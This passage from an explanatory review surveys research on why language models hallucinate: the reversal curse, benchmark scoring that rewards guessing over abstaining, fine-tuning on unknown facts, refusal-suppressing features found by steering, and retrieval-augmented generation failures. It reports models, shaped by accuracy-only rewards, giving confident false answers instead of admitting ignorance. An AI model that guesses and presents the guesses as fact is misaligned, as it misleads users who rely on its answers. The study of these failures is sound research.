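The training loss helps explain this. The sentence about Barrington trains the model to predict the film's title after her name. It never requires the model to predict her name after the title, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified network trained only on forward facts, the weights that would link descriptions back to names stay at zero. The right name then gets the same score as every other name, which matches what Berglund and colleagues observed.

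The reversal curse is weaker in models trained with other objectives. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained with a different objective. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text does not solve the problem either, because most subjects appear rarely and even a huge corpus may state many facts in only one direction. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards.

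Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a recall failure, because models could pick the answer to a reversed question from a list. But the list puts the missing name in the prompt. A model that has only learned to go from the band Love and Money to its bassist, Bobby Paterson, can check each band on the list in that direction. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing possible bands and testing them. In both cases, the model could succeed without having stored a link from the bassist to the band.

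Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that models store one fact that works in both directions. Training methods that reduce the reversal curse worked only if they explicitly made the model predict the name at the other end of the relationship. The networks' internal states suggested that they had stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. On this view, a model can fail a reversed question because it didn't encode the reverse link, even though it encoded the fact as a person would understand it.

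### One wording in training

A model can also fail to answer a question that runs in the same direction as the original text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed this way when they were trained on only one wording of each invented biography. Those models would pass Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, which supplies the text leading up to the answer, but fail the recall questions, which leave that text out.

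Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that used an article's wording and more natural ones. This doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, who varied the wording of the training text, not of the questions. Less popular Wikipedia facts probably appear in fewer wordings, which might explain why models encode them but have difficulty recalling them. Confirming this would require counting the wordings of each fact in a model's training text, which Calderon and colleagues could not do because the developers of most of the models keep that text private.

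### Is hallucination a gap in knowledge?

For small models, missing knowledge explains much of the problem. Gemma 3 4B had not encoded 57% of the benchmark's facts. It had encoded about half as many that it could not recall even with reasoning. The strongest models had more facts that they had encoded but could not recall than facts they had not encoded, at least among facts from Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues' results on separate questions about pairs of scientists also suggest that models often have the fact they need when they choose the wrong person.

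This does not weaken the statistical argument about facts that appear nowhere in the training text. A model that never encountered Lindqvist's birthplace cannot recall it, whatever the prompt or amount of reasoning. Benchmarks built from Wikipedia contain few such facts, so they probably understate how much missing knowledge matters for questions about obscure people or private organisations.

When a fact is in the weights, developers can improve the model's recall of it without adding text about it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do it better. A model that stores a fact but cannot recall it reliably can still give a false answer.

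## Why does the model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A model that lacks a fact, or cannot recall it, could still say "I don't know". Most hallucinations therefore involve two failures: the model has no correct answer available, and it answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

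The two failures can vary separately. Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first without further instructions and then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
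| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When told to guess, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each got about a fifth of the questions right, so they could recall a similar number of answers. Without that instruction, o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini, because GPT-5-mini usually declined when it was unsure. Declining was mostly justified. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

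### Marking that rewards a guess

On most tests, GPT-5-mini's caution would lower its score. Suppose a model is 30% sure that Ada Lindqvist was born in Falun. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering "Falun" scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model maximising its expected score on such a test should never abstain, because whatever it believes, at least one specific answer has some chance of being right.

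A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, with no points for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, and the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. A model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%. The *Nature* version has 3.)

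Few prominent tests give a model credit for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four widely followed leaderboards, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so admitting ignorance could score lower than giving a partly false answer. Specialised hallucination tests exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they have little influence while the main tests reward guessing.

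In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the marking rule in the question. The same model could then guess on an exam that rewards guessing and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. A model that isn't told about the penalty has to infer how cautious to be.

They tested how the marking rule affects the apparent value of a simple check against hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it:

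| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

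A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the check, although it reduced errors in all four models. With a penalty of one point, the check raised every score, whether or not the question stated the rule. The check therefore looks worthwhile mainly because of the penalty. Stating the rule separately helps models adjust to it. Without the check, GPT-5's penalised score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the rule.

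The small gains in the "accuracy, rule stated" column come from a different procedure. Because that rule forbids abstaining, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

### Do test scores shape training?

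Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so marking that favours guessing leads them to choose models that guess. This is plausible, but the experiments measure the scores of finished models and do not show that the marking rule changed how anyone trained them. Kalai and colleagues also write in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

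Researchers could test the argument by starting several training runs from the same base model and choosing between the resulting models, first by accuracy and then by a score that penalises errors. If the argument is right, the models chosen by accuracy should give more false answers and abstain less, even if they can recall the same facts as the others.

In reinforcement learning, scoring affects a model's behaviour more directly. If a correct answer earns a reward of one and everything else earns zero, a guess sometimes earns a reward but "I don't know" never does, so training makes guessing more likely. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, made this argument on a podcast quoted by IBM Think, the company's online magazine. Developers can change the training reward without waiting for public leaderboards to change.

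Leaderboards do not fully determine what developers do. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, pointed out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. She expects some hallucinations to remain however tests are scored, and wants separate tools to check whether a source supports each statement. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows one on a test may still misjudge how cautious a user wants it to be.

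A threshold also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, models were sometimes highly confident in wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. A model that is 90% sure of a false birthplace would still answer under a 75% threshold. Marking can therefore discourage uncertain guesses but not these confident errors.

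### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning might also teach a model to guess. Developers fine-tune base models on answers written by people or by other models, and some of these answers contain facts that the base model never learned. Several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that such examples train a model to make claims it lacks the knowledge to support.

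Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To find out what it knew, they asked it each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and 36% of the facts were unknown by this measure. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on separate questions.

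The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When fine-tuning stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and gave more wrong answers on the test. With an equal mix of known and unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

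Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described the relationship well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K/D − 8.3 · U/D

Here D is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has fitted. If half the examples are unknown, fitting that half lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points.

The damage was greatest when the fine-tuning set contained only facts the model did not know. The base model had answered some test questions correctly with every set of worked examples. After this fine-tuning, accuracy on those questions was 95.6% with early stopping but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. When the fine-tuning set contained only facts the model knew very well, accuracy stayed above 98%.

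Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make its answers about who founded a company less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

Another experiment replaced the answers to all the unknown questions with "I don't know". In the half-and-half mixture, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all test questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the ordinary version at its best. The new labels reduced correct answers by about 7 percentage points and wrong answers by about 35. With these labels, further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

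The study covered only one model and only short answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Qwen model was tested on facts it already knew that were left out of the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. When the data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed high.

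### A habit of guessing, or damage to old facts?

Kaplan and colleagues question whether a habit of guessing explains this fall. They taught the model invented places in real countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both types perfectly. If learning unknown facts simply teaches a model to guess, both types should cause a similar fall.

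Fine-tuning the model on a million invented places with name-like labels lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while fine-tuning on a million random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the drop in accuracy shrank step by step as the researchers replaced more of each name with random characters, from 10.3 points for full names to 2.1 for pure identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of these names followed the same order, with full names the most similar to real cities and pure identifiers the least.

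Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of memory. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan by approximately

η · a · ρ

where η is the size of the training step, a measures how strongly the step pushes towards "Greece", and ρ is the similarity between the network's representations of Bergadena and Milan. If enough such changes accumulate, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The formula explains why similar names cause more damage, though Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict only the order of the results, not their size.

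*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding that, after learning new facts, models give the words in the new answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

These results are good evidence that learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, but weaker evidence against the idea that the model learns a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether the model still correctly answered questions it had known, not whether it became less willing to say "I don't know" to questions it had never known. A model might also learn to guess about anything that looks like a real place name but not about strings that look like computer codes, which would produce a similar pattern. Both effects could occur in the same model.

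The distinction matters for developers because, if new facts damage old ones, keeping the model's predictions from drifting should help. Kaplan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model briefly on known facts, kept a frozen copy, and then penalised later versions when their predictions differed from the copy's. This method, *self-distillation*, reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts. With an ordinary set of 15,000 instructions, accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 7.4. The method does not teach a model to recognise questions it has never been able to answer.

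### Are there too few negative examples?

Alansari and Luqman attribute hallucination to pretraining on too few negative examples, meaning text marked as wrong. Kalai and colleagues agree that the lack of such labels makes it harder to tell valid statements from invalid ones, but argue that labels would not remove every error. For example, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but no number of labels would teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

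"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives its lower bound on the error rate from the Is-It-Valid task, which already includes labelled errors, so adding such labels to the training data would not be enough to prevent hallucination. Labelling "Lindqvist was born in Stockholm" as false would help the model reject that statement, but would not show whether she was born in Falun or Uppsala.

Hamdan and Yuret added wrong answers only in fine-tuning, so their experiment is indirect evidence that pretraining needs more negative examples. The "I don't know" labels in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues address the problem more directly, because they mark what that particular model could not answer. A large collection of false statements would not identify those gaps, since different models lack different facts. The evidence therefore supports training a model on its own gaps more strongly than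 the general claim about pretraining.

Developers could instead change the pretraining loss so that it penalised "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that this might have other undesirable consequences. Researchers do not fully understand why the ordinary loss works so well for producing whole documents, so a change might make models worse overall.

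### A familiar name can switch off refusal

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal state into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active when the prompt named a person, film, song or city that the model knew facts about, and others were active when the name was unfamiliar.

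The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model was running, which is called *steering*. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat version of the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew. Strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about unfamiliar entities that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features therefore affect whether the model answers. They came from autoencoders trained on the base model, which suggests that post-training uses a signal that pretraining already created.

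*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, based on tracing how features influence one another as the model writes a reply. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress these defaults, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about the invented name Michael Batkin, it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

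On this account, the model answers when something suppresses its default refusal, which can happen even when it lacks the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The Anthropic researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall one of his papers.

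The steering experiments are strong evidence that these features can cause or prevent a refusal, but they do not show what share of ordinary hallucinations starts this way. The Anthropic researchers also reported that their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies used models released in 2024. The 2026 experiments by Kaplan, Calderon, Hu and their colleagues did not test for these features, so they are not evidence for or against the mechanism in newer models.

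If refusal depends on how familiar a name is, the risk of hallucination should be greatest for people whom the training text mentions often without stating the fact in question, such as a well-known composer whose birthplace is almost undocumented. Researchers could test this in a model with public training data by comparing refusal rates for familiar and unfamiliar composers whose birthplaces appear equally rarely.

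## Why do models err with the correct document in the prompt?

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering and put what they find in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on recall alone. This method, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), prevents many errors, but a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even when the prompt contains the right one.

### From the search to the answer

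Suppose a user asks where Ada Lindqvist was born, and the collection contains the parish history that places her birth in Falun. Before any question arrives, the system cuts each document into short passages. It then works in four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Search: software compares the question with every passage, usually by turning both into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. A passage about a different Lindqvist may get the highest score.
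2. Selection: the system keeps the few best passages. If it keeps five and the parish history ranks sixth, the answer is lost.
3. Packing: the system places the passages in the prompt, up to a length limit. It may leave out the right passage or cut off its end.
4. Generation: the model writes an answer from the prompt. It may still write "Stockholm".

An error is a retrieval failure if the fact was lost in one of the first three steps, and a grounding failure if the fact was in the prompt but the model made a mistake in the last step.

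### Which step lost the answer?

In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) checked the steps separately for 500 questions with known answers. When Muthyam cut the source paragraphs into 80-token passages and discarded very short leftovers, 23 of the questions lost their answers before the search began. With 140-token passages, only three did.

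For each question, Muthyam then checked whether the search had returned a passage from the right paragraph, whether the prompt contained the answer's words, and whether the model's reply matched the answer exactly. The last column of the table subtracts the share of exact replies from the share of prompts that contained the answer's words. The result is the minimum share of questions on which the model had those words but did not reproduce them.

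| Passages kept | Right paragraph found | Answer's words in the prompt | Exact replies | Words in the prompt, no exact reply (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 42.9% |

When more passages were kept, they included more of the answers, but beyond three passages the replies got worse. Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the model or that the prompt exceeded the 512-token limit.

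The limit may explain much of the fall. The prompt placed the question after the passages, so if the software cut off the end of a long prompt, it may have removed part of the question. With 140-token passages, the model also gave more exact replies for five passages (45%) than for four (26%), the opposite of what we would expect if more text were simply more distracting. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is also small and old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

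Searching a passage for the answer's words is a crude check, because a short answer such as "South" or "5,000" can appear in a passage that has nothing to do with the question. The check also requires knowing the answer in advance.

### Did the text contain enough to answer?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a test that needs only the question and the text. The text is *sufficient* if a plausible answer follows from it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

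Sufficient text can be incorrect. A page that wrongly says Lindqvist was born in Uppsala would be sufficient for the question about her birthplace. The test therefore separates answerable from unanswerable prompts but doesn't check whether the documents are true.

The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example so that it could apply the test to many questions. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, while searching for the known answer's words agreed on 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to sort questions from three benchmarks. One of these, Musique, supplies its own passages, but Gemini labeled them insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

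With sufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered most questions correctly, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, made more errors. With insufficient text, the leading models still answered 35 to 62% of the questions correctly, but they gave more wrong answers and declined more often than with sufficient text.

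Lucky guesses and memory explain many of the correct answers. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a model could guess correctly by chance. For others, the text supplied part of the information and the model's weights supplied the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series. The text named the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model might already know.

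The errors with sufficient text are the best evidence of grounding failure in this study, but some are ambiguous. Sometimes the text contradicted the benchmark's answer, so a model that followed the text was marked wrong. Sometimes the model failed to combine several facts. The rater also makes mistakes, and in the labelled cases, 6.5% of the texts it rated sufficient were not. If a model gave wrong answers to 10 of every 100 questions with supposedly sufficient text, mislabelled texts could account for more than half of those errors.

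Supplying text also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this fall is desirable, because documents help a model answer more questions correctly. Joren and colleagues suspect that any text, even if it does not contain the answer, also makes models more confident.

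### Do models override the evidence they receive?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which step causes most errors. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model itself as the main cause. The researchers took 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They split each question into smaller ones, called *facets*, and retrieved five passages for each facet.

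GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B then answered every facet in three ways: using only the passages, using the passages and their own knowledge, and without any passages. In the first mode, the instructions told the model to reply that it had no answer if the passages did not clearly support one. Elchafei and colleagues sorted the facets by which modes succeeded:

| Label | Pattern | Medical | HotpotQA |
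|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search finds nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misalignment | The passages are on the topic but contradict or do not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | Passages alone fail, but an answer that can draw on memory succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | Memory alone fails, but passages alone succeed | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | All three modes succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

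The researchers conclude that models ignore good evidence four to seven times as often as the search fails to find any. But evidence counts as "overridden" only if at least one answer that could draw on memory succeeded, so the label does not mean that the model gave a wrong answer.

Their own detailed example shows the problem. The question asks which Oklahoma football player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy. The model replied that it had no answer when using only the passages, but correctly named Billy Vessels when using its own knowledge. The passages closely matched the topic, but an automatic check found no support in them for the first facet's answer and very little for the second's. The researchers label both facets "overridden", even though they describe the evidence for the second as insufficient. A more natural reading is that the search missed the answer and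 the model supplied it from its own knowledge.

The labels can also fail to identify cases where the model's memory overrides correct evidence. Suppose the passages correctly give Falun as Lindqvist's birthplace. The model answers "Falun" when it may use only the passages, but "Stockholm" when it may also use its memory or has no passages. Memory overrode the passages, yet the case fits the definition of "helpful" because the model was right with the passages alone and wrong with memory alone.

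Differences between the models also give reason to doubt that "failure" measures the search. All three models received passages from the same search system for the same medical facets, so a failed search should have affected them equally. But the share labelled "failure" was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% or less for the other two, so the label evidently depends on how each model responds.

Letting models use their own knowledge improved their answers on average in every group of questions. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Gemini's score for overlap with the correct answer was 0.47 with passages alone, 0.52 from memory alone and 0.58 with both. But models answered about 30% of questions worse when they could use both, so memory does sometimes interfere. The 28.4% and 42.3% figures do not measure how often this happens.

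### Should the system have declined?

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, August 2026) puts more of the blame on the rule that decides when a system answers. The study gave three commercial RAG systems the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 short factual questions, and repeated the test three times. The documents contained the answers to 982 of the questions. A system that relied on its documents should have declined to answer the other 18.

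| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Answered although the documents had no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | not applicable |

The three systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but differed greatly in how often they declined. CustomGPT.ai usually declined when its search returned no sources, while Google's system almost always answered. Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the risk of hallucination depends mainly on each system's policy on when to decline.

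All three authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the tested systems and has an interest in a measure that rewards declining to answer. They disclose this, and they released the answers and grades so that others can check them. Their product comes third, behind OpenAI and Google, on their main score, which subtracts four points for a wrong answer. The conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at how they interpret the data, but it doesn't discredit the data itself.

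The 18 unanswerable questions account for only a small part of the false answers. Google's system answered them 53 times in 54 attempts, and 33 of those answers were correct. The researchers count these correct answers as violations because the documents did not support them. The other 20 answers were false, compared with 70 false answers to questions that the documents did cover. CustomGPT.ai gave three false answers to the unanswerable questions and 64 to the others.

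Most false answers came with retrieved text, but the main study did not check whether that text contained the answer. On questions that the documents covered, sources accompanied 98% of CustomGPT.ai's errors and 100% of Google's. The researchers infer that the search typically returned text that did not settle the question, and the model answered anyway. Google's system, however, attached text to almost every request, whether its answer was right or wrong, so the 100% figure does not help explain its errors.

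In an earlier trial of CustomGPT.ai, the retrieved text contained the answer in a third of the system's failures, which included unnecessary refusals. At least some of the failures were therefore grounding failures, but the study does not measure their share for Google's system or include OpenAI's in the analysis of causes.

The two studies disagree partly about how to describe the same behavior. Suppose a search returns passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, and the model answers correctly from memory. Even though the answer is correct, Elchafei and colleagues would probably say that the model had overridden the evidence, while do Rosario and colleagues would say that it should have declined because it had no evidence.

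The studies also counted different things. The facet percentages cover all parts of all questions, including those the models got right, while the commercial study analysed wrong answers and refusals. Its questions asked for single facts, and nearly all had a document that stated the answer. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and the models in the facet study were older and mostly smaller. The studies don't establish whether retrieval failures or grounding failures are more common in today's systems. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the model had sufficient text for each wrong answer, and whether that text was correct.

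### When stored and supplied facts conflict

The most common explanation for grounding failures is a conflict between the prompt and what the model's weights encode. If a model has learned to associate Swedish composers with Stockholm, that association may override a passage that mentions Falun. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for this conflict inside Llama 2 7B.

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. *Attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some of them mostly copy words from the prompt. A *feed-forward network* then transforms the result, and earlier research suggests that much of a model's stored knowledge is there. Sun and colleagues gave each part a score:

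- For an attention head, they took the 10% of tokens in the supplied text to which it gave the most weight, and measured how similar the model's internal state for the new token was to its state for those tokens.
- For a feed-forward network, they translated the internal state into next-token probabilities before and after the network acted, and measured how much the probabilities changed.

Sun and colleagues compared these scores for answers that people had labelled as truthful or hallucinated. Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average score in the truthful answers. The feed-forward networks in later layers changed the predictions more in the hallucinated answers. They also found that the model more often lost information after its attention heads had found it than failed to find it.

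The feed-forward score doesn't measure only stored knowledge. A network that lowers the probability of "Falun" from 50% to 20% and raises that of "Stockholm" from 30% to 60% gets the same score as one that makes the reverse change, which might come from using the passage correctly.

To test causation, the researchers added noise to the copying heads and strengthened the suspect feed-forward networks. This affected the model's loss on truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. The result shows that these parts matter for grounded answers, but not that they cause most errors. The opposite change gives better evidence, since strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward networks made Llama models' answers more truthful.

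Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, criticise ReDeEP for not checking whether its scores measure what their names suggest. They propose as a conjecture that an answer is more likely to be a hallucination if the model relies much more on its internal knowledge than on a relevant, correct and sufficient text. For each token, they calculate

H = λI − (1 − λ)E

where I is the use of internal knowledge, E is the use of the supplied text, and λ sets their relative weight.

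Yeh and colleagues estimate E by replacing the documents with random ones and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. If the probability of "Falun" falls from 90% to 5%, the model was using the text. If "Stockholm" has a probability of 60% either way, the text made little difference. They estimate I from how late in the network the final prediction emerges. If "Stockholm" becomes the likely answer only in the last layers, I is high, because they assume that those layers are still adding stored information.

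The measure of change takes meaning into account. With the similarity function that the researchers chose, it simplifies to

E = ½‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the average vectors for the tokens predicted with the real and the random documents, after scaling every token's vector to length one. For questions like the one about Lindqvist, the vectors for two Swedish towns are probably similar, so a switch from "Stockholm" to "Falun" could produce a low score even though the text changed the answer.

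Yeh and colleagues tested their scores on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. As expected, E was higher when the models had documents, and I was higher when they did not. E was also higher for summaries than for answers to questions. These checks are useful, but they do not prove that the scores measure only what they are meant to, because a difficult question could also delay the final prediction, wherever the answer came from.

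The method detected hallucinations well. On one benchmark, it gave a hallucinated answer a higher score than a truthful one in more than 90% of random pairs. But it could do this by measuring a symptom of hallucination rather than its cause.

### Do shortcuts explain errors on tables and graphs?

*Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han et al., ACL 2026) links grounding failure to shortcuts. The paper studies databases of facts converted into lines of text, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The prompt always contained the answer, so a failed search could not explain the errors.

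The researchers define *structural shortcut reliance* as the model's attention to "core" facts minus its attention to the other facts. If 86% of the attention goes to the core facts and 14% to the others, the score is 0.72, which was about the median. A second score measures how similar the model's internal state is to the supplied facts while it writes the answer.

Across 5,000 questions about films, Llama 2 7B's wrong answers had slightly higher shortcut scores and lower similarity scores on average than its correct ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the correlations with whether an answer was wrong were only about 0.05 and 0.15 in size, so the scores account for about 0.3% and 2% of the variation.

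The word "shortcut" is also questionable here, because it implies that the model follows a surface pattern that happens to work. The core facts are those on the shortest path from the subject of the question to the correct answer. If a user asks when the film *Conspiracy* came out, the core fact is the line that gives the year 2001. A model that concentrates on this line is using the right evidence.

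The results by group are mixed. Li and colleagues divided the answers at the median of each score and calculated the share of wrong answers:

| Attention to core facts | Similarity to supplied facts | One-step film questions | Two-step film questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

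Concentrating on the core facts was associated with many more errors on two-step questions, but half as many on one-step questions with low similarity. On tables, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time in every group, so neither score distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones very well.

Low similarity was more consistently associated with errors. But an answer that appears nowhere in the supplied facts should resemble them less, so the low score could be a result of the error rather than its cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. The two scores together worked well as a detector, but the researchers used the correct answer to find the core facts, so the detector as tested would not work for a user who doesn't already know the answer.

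### Which of these failures come from training?

Information lost in splitting documents, searching them and packing the results into the prompt has nothing to do with how developers trained the model that writes the answer. The policy on when to decline to answer is harder to classify, because the commercial systems used different models, search software and instructions. Their refusal rates therefore reflect both training and product design.

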